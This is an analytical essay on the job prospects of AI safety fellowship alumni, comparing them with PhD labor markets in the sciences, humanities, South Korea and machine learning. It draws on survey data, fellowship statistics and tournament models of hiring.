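The main evidence on repeated AI safety fellowships is Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which analyzes 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships that could lead directly to a job. Of these people, 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship; 12.4% had done one before and 11.1% did one afterward. Clay thought 11.1% was surprisingly high, since none of the nine programs is designed to be much more senior than the others.

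The share of participants who went on to another fellowship was 6.9% for MATS, 19.4% for Talos, which places people in policy jobs, and 20.2% for ERA, a research fellowship. Clay suggests that ERA may serve as an earlier step than its reputation implies.

Few people in the data seem to have done three or more fellowships. If 80 had done another fellowship before, 72 did one after, and 139 did either, then 13 must have done both, or 2% of the total. But the profiles include current fellows, who haven't had time to do another, and people often leave less prestigious programs off LinkedIn. Places are also scarce, and someone who applied for five more fellowships and got into none would count as having done only one.

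Clay also estimated that about 80% of the alumni were still working in AI safety. Clay made the estimate quickly, partly with AI tools and without a formal definition of safety work, and describes it as only a rough indication. Alumni who left the field may also be less likely to list a safety fellowship on their profile. Even an accurate figure would not show how many alumni had found lasting jobs, because it could include people on temporary grants or further fellowships.

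A commenter on Clay's post replied that fellowships provide money and mentoring for a career change, which might reasonably take some people three months and others six. This is a good answer to the worry about second fellowships. Two fellowships take about six months, while biomedical postdocs average 4.5 years, so a software engineer who does two fellowships has lost little time if a job follows.

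The reply is less convincing for someone who does two fellowships, lives on a grant for a year and then applies for a third fellowship. Clay's figures can't show how common that is, because they don't cover independent grants or the unpaid months between programs. Fellowship programs could find out by asking alumni each year what they were doing, who was paying for it, and whether they would have taken a permanent job.

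## What happens to PhD holders who leave academic research

The harm a tournament causes depends on what its losers get. Few science PhDs who leave universities end up unemployed, and companies tend to pay them more than universities pay professors. The outlook is worse for people with humanities doctorates and for new graduates in some countries.

### Jobs and pay after a science PhD

NCSES's *Survey of Doctorate Recipients* (2025) covers people of all ages who earned research doctorates in science, engineering or health from American universities. In February 2023, 1.2% of those in the US labor force were unemployed. Another 16,600 people hadn't retired but were neither working nor looking for work. Counting all of them as unemployed would raise the rate to only about 3%. NCSES's *Unemployment rate among U.S. residing doctoral scientists and engineers* gives rates by broad field, which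 ranged from 0.7% in psychology to 1.6% in mathematics and statistics. Undark reports that the national unemployment rate in 2024 was more than twice the rate for people with doctorates.

Pay is better evidence of how good the jobs are. These are NCSES's median salaries for full-time work in 2023:

| Field of PhD | Tenured faculty | University staff not on the tenure track | For-profit companies |
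|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and environmental sciences | $130,000 | $88,000 | $168,000 |
| Physical and earth sciences | $119,000 | $84,000 | $165,000 |
| Engineering | $143,000 | $99,000 | $180,000 |
| Social sciences | $117,000 | $79,000 | $175,000 |

In all four fields, companies paid PhD holders more than universities paid even tenured faculty. The lowest salaries went to those in university jobs without a route to tenure, so staying at a university may be the worst financial option for people who can't get a tenure-track job.

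### How many of the jobs use the training

The 2023 tables don't include job satisfaction. The better evidence on how people use their doctorates comes from the UK. Vitae's *What do researchers do?* (2026) analyzes an official survey of people who had earned doctorates at UK universities 15 months earlier, of whom 91% were working and fewer than 3% were unemployed. According to Vitae, 77% used their research skills most or all of the time, 57% had needed the doctorate to get their job, and 14% said it had been neither necessary nor an advantage.

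The 57% includes people who stayed in universities, who made up 41% of those working in the UK. If every university job required a doctorate, only about 27% of the jobs elsewhere did. That fits Siddhartha Roy's view that a master's degree is enough for most non-academic work.

Hancock (2023), in *Knowledge or science-based economy?*, looked at 4,731 British PhDs from the classes of 2008/9 and 2010/11, three and a half years after they graduated. Of those with jobs that Hancock could classify, 70% worked outside academia, with 38% doing research and 32% doing something else, such as schoolteaching or management consulting. Hancock counted a job as research if it seemed to involve research and the person said it formally required something they had gained from the PhD.

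The 38% is probably too high. Doctors and clinical psychologists held 22% of the research jobs outside academia, and many of them presumably spend most of their time with patients. Vitae's *What do researchers do?* (2022) found that only 10% of recent graduates had research jobs outside universities, while another 27% worked in other occupations common among people with doctorates.

In Hancock's data, people outside academia were almost as likely to be satisfied with their careers (92.8%) as people in it (94.2%). The gap between research and other jobs was somewhat larger. Outside academia, 95.7% of people in research jobs were satisfied, compared with 89.3% of people in other jobs.

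### The humanities

People with humanities doctorates have fewer research jobs open to them outside academia. Adjusting for differences in university, age, gender and background, Hancock estimated that the likelihood of PhDs outside academia being in research jobs was 68% in the biological sciences, 56% in the physical sciences and engineering, 31% in the social sciences and 24% in the arts and humanities. Arts and humanities graduates in non-research jobs were the least satisfied group, with 79% satisfied, and Hancock concludes that many of them hadn't chosen to leave research. Some may use their training more than these figures indicate, since historians find it harder than biochemists to say which part of a job their PhD prepared them for.

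The American salary survey doesn't cover the humanities, but graduates' first jobs suggest the same pattern. Among 2024 graduates who had a job other than a postdoc lined up in the United States, NCSES found that 14% of engineers and 18% of physical scientists were going into academia. The share was 63% for graduates outside science and engineering, a group that includes education and business as well as the humanities. Working outside academia is therefore normal for an engineer but less common for a historian.

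### New doctorates in South Korea

A third of the 10,498 people who earned doctorates in South Korea in 2025 had no job, according to Herald Business's *Record number of doctorates awarded even as PhD-level jobs fall short* (2026). Officials classed 27.7% of the graduates as unemployed and 5.6% as economically inactive, meaning they weren't looking for work.

The Korean survey records people's situation as they graduate, while the American rate of 1.2% covers everyone from new graduates to professors near retirement, so the two aren't directly comparable. A fairer comparison is with the 30% of American science and engineering graduates in 2024 who had no definite job or postdoc at graduation. The Korean total is only slightly worse than that.

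Young Koreans did much worse, however, with 45% of graduates under 35 jobless. American science PhDs mostly graduate at around that age or younger, while many of the Korean graduates in their forties probably kept the jobs they already had. The overall jobless rate had also risen by 3.7 percentage points in a year, the largest increase since the survey began in 2014. Korean universities cut 617 full-time faculty posts that year and added 4,261 instructors off the tenure track. Among arts and humanities graduates who had jobs, 27% earned less than 20 million won a year, or about $13,000. The survey doesn't cover how many of the jobless found work in the following months, which matters a great deal for judging how bad the situation is.

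### People the surveys miss

These figures don't measure what a particular person gains or loses by leaving. People who join companies are more likely than others to have skills that companies want. A biologist who studies frog populations can't expect $168,000 just because that is the median for biologists in industry. A professor who seems underpaid may have turned down a much better offer.

Satisfaction figures also combine people who wanted to leave with people who had to. Suppose 80% of those outside academia left willingly and 97% of them are satisfied, while the other 20% left because they couldn't get an academic post and only 76% of them are satisfied. Overall satisfaction would then be 92.8%, the figure Hancock found, even though those who couldn't get a post would be eight times as likely to be dissatisfied as those who left willingly. Hancock's data don't include what people had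 hoped to do, so they can't be used to separate the two groups.

Asking people whether they left by choice wouldn't fully solve this. Fawcett's *More than academia*, a survey of PhD students for a British think tank, found that 46% named academia as their first-choice sector. According to Dementia Researcher, a site for early-career scientists, only 24% of the rest said they weren't interested in an academic research career, while 62% found the funding climate discouraging. Students who give up on academia because of the funding climate have both chosen to leave and been driven out.

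These satisfaction figures may also be too high because many people didn't respond. Hancock's response rate was 39.5% and Vitae's was about 45%. People who are out of work or embarrassed about their jobs may be harder to find and less willing to fill in a form from their old university. If only 75% of the non-respondents outside academia were satisfied, the overall share would be about 82% rather than 93%. Most would still be satisfied, but the share who weren't would rise from 7% to about 18%.

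### What the years of training cost

A good job after the PhD may still not make up for the time the degree took. In Vitae's data, full-time workers with new doctorates earned a median of £42,000, compared with £29,000 for people who had finished a first degree equally recently. This comparison overstates the doctorate's financial benefit, because the people with first degrees are several years younger. The right comparison is with someone who started work instead of a PhD and has been getting raises since.

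According to National Science Foundation figures reported by Chemjobber (2020), a blog about chemistry jobs, the median person who earned a chemistry doctorate in 2019 was 28.9 years old and had started graduate school 5.8 years earlier. A student who lived on $35,000 a year when a job would have paid $65,000 would give up $174,000 over that time. If the PhD then raised their salary by $15,000 a year, making up the loss would take almost 12 years, even ignoring interest.

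Doing a postdoc adds to the loss. The biomedical scientists in Kahn and Ginther's study who did postdocs and then worked in industry lost about $240,000 on average, which would bring the total above $400,000. Someone with a secure job and a high salary at 45 may therefore still have lost a lot of money by trying to become a professor.

### Where people who leave AI safety go

Much less is known about people who try to become AI safety researchers and stop. The surveys cover people who got into fellowships, so they leave out anyone who studied for a year, applied to several programs and got into none.

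Christopher Clay roughly estimated in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* that 80% of fellowship alumni still worked in the field. Clay didn't publish a breakdown of what the other 20% were doing, and thought the LinkedIn profiles behind the estimate covered only a third to a half of all alumni. If half of the alumni not covered were still in the field, the overall share would be 60% to 65%.

MATS (2024) surveyed alumni of its first four programs, and 72 (46%) responded. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment and 29% were doing alignment research independently, some of whom may have been looking for a job. About 15 people were doing something else. One was an academic postdoc on an unrelated topic who thought about alignment in their spare time. Another had applied for safety jobs for years, found living on short grants too stressful, and begun to doubt that their work would make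 a difference.

A later MATS survey doesn't fill the gap, because its respondents were, according to MATS (2026), heavily skewed toward engaged and successful alumni. The survey's table also lists 94% of respondents from the most recent cohort at AI safety organizations and 100% at frontier labs (the companies that build the most advanced AI), so the categories must overlap or the figures must be wrong.

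Some people stop doing research but stay in the field. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists former research fellows at policy institutes, government bodies and Coefficient Giving. One of them, Claire Dennis, went on to the Centre for the Governance of AI and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. ERA picked these people to show what its fellows can achieve, so the list can't be used to estimate how common such moves are. Nobody seems to have counted the people who move into operations, such as running offices and programs, or who go back to ordinary software jobs. For former software engineers, going back is probably the most common choice.

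### Why a short attempt costs less

A fellowship is cheap compared with a PhD. For its summer 2026 program, MATS offered a $15,000 stipend for 12 weeks, plus housing and meals. A software engineer who normally earns $150,000 a year would have made about $35,000 in that time, so the fellowship costs them at most $20,000, about a ninth of what the chemist gave up. An engineer who returns to work after three months also has little to explain to an employer.

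Most of the cost of trying comes from outside the fellowship. If the same engineer also spends a year without pay, studying and applying for jobs, the total rises to $170,000, almost as much as the chemist's PhD, and the chemist at least gets a degree. The low cost of a fellowship is a good reason to try one, but it understates the total cost for people who quit their jobs first. Someone who studies in the evenings and leaves work only after getting a place avoids most of the loss.

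The attempt can also have less obvious downsides. One MATS alum thought they would have become a better engineer if they had stayed in their machine learning job, which involved harder technical problems. Another left feeling that they had no place in the AI safety community, though they wondered whether this was useful to find out.

### Skills that make AI more capable

Much of what empirical safety researchers learn, such as how to train language models and run experiments on them, is also useful for building more capable models. If they don't find a safety job, an AI company may hire them for other work at a high salary, which is a better outside option than most biologists have. Someone who has spent the same time on mathematical theories of alignment, or on policy, has less to offer such a company.

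Hardly anyone thinks a chemist's training has backfired when the chemist leaves a university for a drug company, but many people in AI safety would think so if a fellow went to work on AI capabilities, because they believe more capable AI creates the danger. In MATS's 2024 survey, only one person out of 72 was doing such work. Two more people reported capabilities work but answered too late to be included in the statistics. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. More recent informal estimates are higher, with about 4.5% of fellows in non-safety jobs at leading AI companies and one capabilities job for every eight safety jobs among MATS alumni.

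Defenders of the fellowships reply that safety is the smaller field, so each additional person makes a bigger difference there. Suppose 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and a program sends 50 people into each. The capabilities workforce grows by 0.5% and the safety workforce by 5%. If only one person took a capabilities job for every eight who took safety jobs, the difference in growth rates would favor safety even more.

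That reply is strong if the relative size of the two fields matters most, but weaker if the time the world has to prepare matters most, because 50 more capabilities researchers shorten that time however many people work on safety. Classifying researchers by job title can also mislead, since some safety research makes AI products more useful and so helps companies sell and develop them. Critics also argue that earlier efforts to interest talented people in AI risk helped create OpenAI and Anthropic. But anyone who blames those efforts for the companies should also credit them with much of today's safety research.

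*The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a Coefficient Giving staff member, argues that recruiting and training people for the field has been extremely valuable on the whole. Coefficient Giving has funded much of that work, including MATS and BlueDot, so its staff know the programs well but are not neutral. The disagreement over this work's value is mostly about how dangerous faster AI progress is, which better data on alumni careers wouldn't resolve.

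## Machine learning, where industry outbids universities

A biologist who doesn't get a professorship may have spent years on low pay before joining a company. Someone with a PhD in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, can often go straight to a company research job at a salary few universities could match. Universities sometimes can't find anyone to take a post in this field.

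The main figures come from the Taulbee Survey, which the Computing Research Association sends each year to American and Canadian departments that award doctorates in computing. The latest edition, *Taulbee Survey 2025*, covers graduates from the 2024–25 academic year.

### Where computing PhDs go

American departments knew what 1,515 of these graduates did next. According to the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*, 62% went to industry, 32% to academia and 3% to government. Only 11 people were unemployed, but the departments had lost track of another 578, whose outcomes may be worse.

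Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses earlier Taulbee data to track new AI PhDs who went into industry, academia or government. Industry's share of this group rose from 49% in 2010 to 77% in 2022, then fell to 65% in 2024.

For a longer view, NCSES's *Employment sector of research doctorate recipients with definite postgraduation commitments* gives the share of first jobs in the United States that were in industry, leaving out postdocs:

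| Year of PhD | Computing | Biological and biomedical sciences |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 50% | 26% |
| 1999 | 55% | 34% |
| 2004 | 39% | 28% |
| 2014 | 72% | 44% |
| 2024 | 65% | 52% |

Industry's share of computing jobs rose by 26 percentage points from 2004 to 2024, but by only 11 points since 1999. The share was at a low point in 2004, probably because of the dot-com crash, so trends that start there look steeper than they should.

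Biology has also moved much closer to computing than its reputation suggests. The two fields differ more in how many graduates take postdocs. More than half of biology graduates with definite plans in 2024 were going to a postdoc. NCSES's *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans* puts the share in computing at about a quarter.

### Scarcity or choice

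Undark reports that around 11% of computing PhDs in the 2022–23 survey whose employment was known took tenure-track posts. The following year's figures, in *Taulbee Survey 2024* (Siek and Batten, 2025), work out at 11.7% of those who stayed in the United States or Canada, and 8.2% (38 of 463) of those in AI and machine learning. These figures cover first jobs, so a few more graduates will become professors after a postdoc.

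The computing figure is close to the 12.4% that Roy and colleagues calculated for engineers, and the academic reproduction number leads to almost the same result. The median computing program awarded 0.45 doctorates per tenure-track professor in 2025, which amounts to nine per professor over a 20-year career. If the number of posts stays the same, there is one vacancy for every nine graduates, or about 11%, so computing is at least as crowded as engineering by this measure.

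Yet departments struggle to fill the posts they have. The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* reports that departments tried to hire 388 assistant professors in 2025 and hired 303, or 78%. Departments gave 98 answers when asked why posts of any kind had stayed empty. In 46% of the answers, candidates had turned down the department's offers, and in 21% the department hadn't found anyone who met its hiring goals. In another 15% the search was still going on, so the final fill rate was probably somewhat higher.

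There are too few faculty posts for most new computer science PhDs to become professors, even if they want to. The departments in the survey awarded about 2,200 doctorates that year and had 388 posts to fill, enough for at most 18% of the new graduates. The 85 posts left unfilled would have employed about 4% of them. New graduates also compete with people who graduated earlier. Of the new assistant professors whose previous position was reported, 38% were recent postdocs, 34% came from other universities, and only 17% had just finished a PhD.

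Refused offers are better evidence about the strongest candidates than about the rest. Several departments may want the same candidate, who can accept only one offer, and the survey doesn't record whether those who refused went to a company or to another university. A department whose first choice refuses could go down its list, but some would evidently rather leave the post empty for a year. So the strongest candidates have a real choice, while many of the others would find few openings if they wanted a professorship. As with engineers, we lack a figure for how many want one.

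Spending more on AI at universities won't necessarily change this. Johns Hopkins University is setting up a $2 billion data science and AI institute. According to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), the institute plans to hire over 100 tenure-track professors and enroll 750 PhD students, so the students would outnumber the new posts several times over.

### What universities lose

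When professors leave for companies, their students may also be worse off. Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, studied departures of AI professors from 2004 to 2018 and found that students from the affected universities founded fewer AI startups and raised less money for them. The effect was significant when universities lost tenured professors, professors at top universities, or specialists in deep learning (many-layered neural networks).

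Gofman and Jin tested whether local shocks, such as a university's decline or a bad period for startups in its city, explained the drop in startups after professors left, and found this unlikely. The best-fitting explanation was that the founders had learned less about AI. *The AI brain drain*, Simon Business School's account of an early draft, adds that the harm was greatest for students who enrolled after the professor had left, and greatest of all for PhD students. One would expect this pattern if the loss of teaching was the cause. But startups are a narrow measure, and the professors' work at their new employers may have been worth more than the lost startups.

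AI safety researchers who move to companies can still teach by mentoring fellows, but whether they continue to do so depends on their employers.

A 2023 paper in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson describes the wider shift. In MIT Sloan's summary, industry now leads the basic AI research that used to belong to universities, and Thompson thinks academics are being priced out. According to the paper, the share of new North American AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. The comparison starts from the same low year as before, but the starting year alone can't explain a rise that large.

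Output has shifted even further toward industry, which produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to United Nations University. Counting models favors organizations that can afford to train large ones, and it is a poor measure of who has the ideas. Industry's share still matters to outside researchers because several leading developers no longer disclose how they train their most expensive systems.

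The loss of professors to industry seems to have slowed. Of the faculty departures that computing departments reported in 2025, only 7.5% were to industry, 39% were retirements, and 38% were moves to other academic posts. Those figures cover all of computing, so AI specialists may still be leaving for industry at a higher rate.

### Whether hiring has cooled

Company hiring of new AI PhDs stayed flat after 2022. According to a Stanford HAI report, industry hired 280 in 2022, 278 in 2023 and 288 in 2024, while the number going into academia rose from 79 to 145. (One of the report's highlights describes industry's *share* as flat, but the number hired was flat, not the share.) Stanford HAI sees this as a challenge to the idea of a brain drain.

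Most of the academic jobs weren't professorships, so that reading is too optimistic. Among the same 145 people, Siek and Batten count 62 postdocs and 38 tenure-track posts, with the rest in research, teaching and other departments. NCSES found that the share of computing graduates taking postdocs rose by 6 percentage points between 2023 and 2024. Some may have needed a postdoc for the academic career they wanted, but others probably took one because companies weren't hiring, much as life scientists do.

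Across all of computing, industry's share of new PhDs with known jobs fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then recovered to 61.4% in 2025. The number of computer science doctorates also rose by 16% in 2025. If departments tracked a similar share of graduates in both years, companies must have hired roughly 30% more new PhDs than in 2024.

Projected pay, however, has fallen. *Computer science PhD salaries projected to drop again in 2026* (Ngo, 2026) reports that the National Association of Colleges and Employers projects an average starting salary of $121,667, down 4.2% from 2025, after a fall of 9.2% the year before. Together that is a drop of 13%, before inflation. Companies may simply be able to pay less when a record number of people are graduating. These projections are thin evidence about 2026, but they don't suggest that the average graduate receives anything like the pay packages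 that make the news, which go to a few people.

New doctoral enrollment in computer science fell by 15% in 2025, and the Computing Research Association expects the drop to reduce the number of PhDs in the early 2030s.

### What a good outside option changes

In Lazear and Rosen's model, a better job for the loser works like a larger second prize. In the earlier example, with prizes of 12 and 2 and the lower level of luck, each worker made an effort of 2.8 and the contest was worth about 3 to them. If the loser can instead get a job worth 7, the spread falls from 10 to 5, so effort halves to 1.4 and costs about 1. The average prize rises to 9.5, which makes the contest worth about 8.5. People compete less hard, and many more of them want to enter.

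This depends on whether the good job requires the training. If people could get the job worth 7 without entering the contest, entering would leave them only 1.5 better off. AI companies hire many people without doctorates, so machine learning falls between these two cases. Still, applications to the doctoral programs that the Computing Research Association tracks rose by 78% between 2022 and 2025. Good alternatives can make the losers better off while also attracting more entrants.

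Company offers also change who stays in universities. If two researchers would each give up $60,000 a year for academic freedom, the one whose company offer pays $50,000 more than the university will stay, and the one whose offer pays $200,000 more will leave. If companies can spot talent even moderately well, universities will lose some of their best people this way, and a professorship will be a weaker sign of having been the best candidate.

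People still compete for jobs at the frontier, however. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* argues that frontier research now has fixed costs that few academic institutions can meet. Someone who wants to work on the most advanced models therefore has to get into one of a few companies, which may be harder than getting a professorship. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* warns of monopsony, which in a labor market means too few employers. Most machine learning PhDs have many possible employers, but those who will only be happy at a leading laboratory have just a handful. The Taulbee figures can't show how many of them try and fail, because all companies are grouped under one heading.

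### Machine learning or biomedicine as the model for AI safety

Machine learning is the better comparison for pay in technical AI safety, at least for people whose skills AI companies also want. It fits less well for someone whose only research experience is a twelve-week fellowship, since many of the offers described here went to people with a doctorate and publications.

Machine learning differs most from AI safety in what people want from the work. Of the 288 AI PhDs who went into industry in 2024, 213 took research jobs, so a machine learning researcher who misses out on a professorship can usually go on doing research. A safety researcher who takes an ordinary job at an AI company stops working on safety, and may believe that the job makes things worse. In the model, the fallback might pay 7 but be worth only 2 to them. They would then face the same contest as before and have the same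 reason to keep trying for too long, however good the salary they are turning down. Safety researchers may therefore behave more like biomedical researchers, even if what they could earn is closer to pay in machine learning.

Machine learning helps explain how a field can have a shortage and a surplus at once. Computing departments filled only 57% of their searches for associate professors in 2025, compared with 78% for assistant professors, while most new PhDs had no chance of either job. Safety organizations that compete with AI companies for experienced researchers could easily have the same trouble filling senior posts, and those vacancies would not help beginners.

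The fallback is also less secure than a biologist's in one respect. A biologist who can't get an academic post because public grants are scarce may still find work at a drug company. Safety researchers at AI companies would fall back on machine learning jobs at those same companies, so a bad year for the industry could eliminate both kinds of job.

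## How AI safety hiring differs from faculty hiring

The best-known AI safety fellowships reject more than 90% of applicants, while the organizations that fellows hope to join say good staff are hard to find. A similar combination occurs in universities, where the number of faculty posts barely grows. AI safety is growing quickly, so the combination could have a different cause there.

### Applicants and fellows

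MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the number of completed applications for its last five cohorts with full data:

| Cohort | Completed applications |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1,184 |
| 7 | 878 |
| 8 | 1,454 |
| 9 | 1,296 |
| 10 (summer 2026) | 2,210 |

Applications to MATS rose by 87% in the two years after cohort 6, or about 37% a year. They grew two and a half times between cohorts 7 and 10, but cohort 7 had unusually few. The number of places has grown more slowly. Ryan Kidd of MATS, in the discussion below *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), reports that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and about 7% of those who completed every stage in summer 2025. By summer 2026 the share was between 5% and 6%.

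Other programs are at least as selective. Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London with about 25 places per cohort, typically accepts 3% of applicants and estimates that similar programs accept 1% to 5%. A person's overall odds are better, because people apply to several programs. If 3,000 people each apply to five programs with 450 places in total, and nobody takes two places, the programs accept 3% of applications but 15% of the people get in.

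*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish a research fellowship in 2026. Kairos and Constellation, which both run AI safety training programs, give the same range. The two estimates probably aren't independent, since a recent Constellation fellow wrote *Talent Constraints*. About 20 programs account for this total, an average of 100 or more fellows each. Pivotal takes only 25 at a time and MATS about 120, so large part-time programs probably supply many of the rest. People on those programs are often students or already employed, and may not be looking for work when the program ends.

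### Openings, and a conflict in the numbers

The number of openings depends on growth and departures, as it does for faculty posts. The 40% annual growth implied by Stephen McAleese's two counts of the field is probably too high, because the 2025 count included organizations that the 2022 count had missed. The trends that McAleese fitted to the newer data give 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff, or 25% overall. Kidd also uses 25% for research talent. If a tenth of the staff leave each year, which is an assumption, then

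1,100 × (0.25 + 0.10) = 385 openings a year

Fewer than 190 of those would be technical. There would be five or six fellows for every opening, even without counting earlier cohorts or people who never did a fellowship. That isn't far from the eight engineering PhDs per professorship.

But these figures conflict with what alumni seem to be doing. Christopher Clay's rough estimate was that 80% of fellowship alumni still worked in AI safety. If 80% of this year's fellows stayed, 1,600 to 2,000 people would need somewhere to work, at least four times the number of openings. The field would have to be much larger than 1,100 to take them:

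| People in the field | Openings a year at 25% growth | Openings a year at 40% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 385 | 550 |
| 3,000 | 1,050 | 1,500 |
| 5,000 | 1,750 | 2,500 |

The staff count is probably the weakest figure, since it misses many people outside dedicated safety organizations. Kairos and Constellation write that a few thousand researchers already work in the field, though they don't explain how they counted. Job advertisements also suggest that 385 is too low. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers three years of AI safety postings on the 80,000 Hours job board, an average of about 1,200 a year. Some of those will be repeats, or security jobs at AI companies that a strict count would leave out, but many other jobs never reach a job board.

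The 80% figure is also a poor guide to this year's fellows because it comes from earlier, smaller cohorts of programs that could lead directly to a job.

Less extreme assumptions give two fellows for every opening instead of six. Suppose 2,250 fellowships end this year, held by 1,800 people because some do more than one. If half of those people go straight into safety jobs, they need 900 openings, which a field of about 2,600 people would have. Some of the other half would be students who weren't looking for a safety job. So there is probably a surplus of junior researchers, but nobody has the data to say how large it is.

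### Taking the best candidate or everyone who is good enough

Some AI safety programs seem to admit people by a fixed standard rather than by rank, so they aren't tournaments in Lazear and Rosen's sense. According to *Talent Constraints*, many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. Pivotal rejects 97% of applicants but pays $1,000 to anyone who recommends a person it then accepts, which suggests it thinks it could still find better applicants.

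Junior research jobs look more like a tournament. Kairos and Constellation report that, in their experience and that of organizations they know, an advertisement for a research post often attracts dozens of qualified applicants. An organization with one post has to turn most of them away, just as a faculty search committee does. Some of the larger organizations MATS interviewed could have taken on more people but had internal limits on headcount.

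Unlike faculty candidates, people in AI safety can sometimes create jobs. MATS reports that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 have founded AI safety organizations. If ten alumni out of 100 each founded an organization that employed five other people, they would create 50 jobs besides their own. Most new organizations won't do that well. *Talent Constraints* roughly estimates that founders start a few tens of them each year, that fewer survive, and that perhaps only a handful have much impact. Founders also need credibility to raise money, and they usually get it by first succeeding as researchers.

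### Security and pay

AI safety jobs don't come with tenure, so they offer less security than a new professor may eventually have, but they also open up more often. At the assumed turnover of 10%, a post becomes vacant every ten years on average, compared with every 20 years or more for a professorship. Someone who narrowly misses a safety job is therefore more likely to get another chance than someone who narrowly misses a professorship.

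AI safety doesn't seem to offer its leaders a prize like the president's salary in Lazear and Rosen's company. Kidd argues that researchers often get higher pay, more status and better access to offices and advisers than the founders and leaders of organizations, and *Talent Constraints* finds little extra reward for the risk and responsibility of leading one. If they are right, the strongest incentive is to become a researcher rather than to rise through an organization. Neither provides salary data, and Kidd, who founded an organization, acknowledges a conflict of interest.

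Low pay at the entry level is less of a problem in AI safety than in academia. For autumn 2026, MATS offered fellows $5,000 a month, roughly a biomedical postdoc's salary, plus housing, meals and travel. The fellowship lasts ten weeks, rather than the several years of a postdoc.

### Employers, speed and credentials

A new PhD who wants to be a professor can apply to dozens of universities. In technical AI safety, a few companies have a large share of the best-paid jobs, and they increasingly train the people they hire. Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined it full-time. It has had a little over 200 fellows since early 2025, so that is probably between 50 and 70 people, which is a lot for a field with perhaps a few hundred technical openings a year. OpenAI started its own pilot safety fellowship in September 2026, which runs until February.

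A company that has watched a fellow work for four months has good reason to prefer them to a stranger, so an applicant rejected from the fellowship may also lose their best chance of a job there. Other safety jobs at these companies are effectively closed to newcomers. MATS Research found that the companies' own engineers, who already know the systems, fill many of the jobs building safety methods into products. This work takes years of software experience, and people outside the companies can't practice it.

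AI safety hiring is much quicker than faculty hiring. A rejected faculty candidate usually waits for the next year's searches, while a rejected fellowship applicant may find another program opening within weeks. But the speed also leaves employers less sure of candidates' abilities. Some told MATS Research that a three-month project is often too short to tell who can work independently and who does well only under close supervision.

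Formal qualifications matter less than in faculty hiring, at least for research roles. Anthropic does not require a PhD, publications or earlier machine learning experience. MATS's applicant data do not clearly show a shift away from doctorates. The share of applicants with a doctoral education rose from 20% to 28% over the four cohorts ending with cohort 9, then fell to 8% in cohort 10. The education levels recorded for cohort 10 add up to only 75%, so a change in how MATS collected the data could explain the fall.

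Policy jobs can have stricter requirements than research jobs. Some government posts require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree, and most of the work on American or European policy is in Washington or Brussels. An applicant who meets all the requirements may have few rivals, because even a better analyst can't compete without the required citizenship.

### Too few people to supervise

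The most detailed evidence on why employers reject so many juniors comes from MATS Research's 23 interviews in late 2025. The main explanation was a shortage of senior researchers to supervise them. Each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors well, so an organization may have money for more staff and still be unable to hire them. It then looks for people who need little supervision, which favors experienced applicants.

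A shortage of supervisors explains such selective hiring better than a shortage of posts does. It also helps explain why employers rely on recommendations from people they trust. If supervisors are scarce, a bad hire wastes their time as well as a salary.

The interviews are limited evidence because MATS chose the organizations, most of them worked on technical research, and the published account contains impressions instead of counts. MATS also has an interest in concluding that fellowships are a crucial source of staff. Its finding that employers can't absorb the juniors they already have is more credible, because it is awkward for an organization that trains juniors.

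Other MATS data seem to contradict the shortage of supervisors. Kidd reports that mentor applications have been growing by 50% a year, and that MATS accepted 27% of applicants for winter 2026, down from 100% in summer 2022. MATS would be unlikely to reject almost three-quarters of would-be mentors if supervisors were scarce in every sense.

One possible explanation is that MATS doubts that most volunteers would be good mentors. Another is that many researchers could want a fellow without being able to hire one. A mentor gets about twelve weeks of free help, while an employer has to pay a junior researcher and may have to guide them for years.

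People in the field also disagree about who is a good researcher. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in reply to Kidd that the typical MATS fellow has been worse in each recent cohort, and that many can't explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd answered that mentors' ratings, coding scores and job placements have improved, and that MATS has moved from theoretical work toward experiments. Both could be right, because they want different things from fellows. Another commenter accused MATS of dropping nearly all the mentors who worked on the hardest technical problems. On that view, adding more supervisors like the current ones wouldn't relieve the shortage that matters.

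A field's supervision capacity is the number of junior researchers its senior people can guide well. Unlike a fixed number of professorships, it can grow as juniors gain experience and become supervisors. Suppose 200 supervisors each guide two juniors at a time, and each junior needs two years of guidance. The field then has places for 200 new juniors a year. If half of those who finish become supervisors, the field gains 100 supervisors in a year, which increases capacity by half before departures. If only one in ten does, it gains 20, just enough to replace those who leave if annual turnover is 10%.

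Professors also train people who can do their job, but a university doesn't create a new professorship because a student has learned to do it. In AI safety, a funder might well pay for a new team if a good person wanted to lead one. But juniors have to stay long enough to learn to lead, and a series of short projects may not teach them that.

### Jobs that research training doesn't fill

Some non-research jobs stay open for a different reason, a lack of qualified applicants. Kairos and Constellation report that advertisements for posts such as program manager or chief of staff often attract between zero and five applicants who meet the basic requirements, even when hundreds apply. They count about seven fellowships for this kind of work, with around 300 fellows this year, compared with more than 2,000 research fellows. *Talent Constraints* finds that experienced heads of operations are especially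 scarce, and that without one an organization may be unable to take on more researchers.

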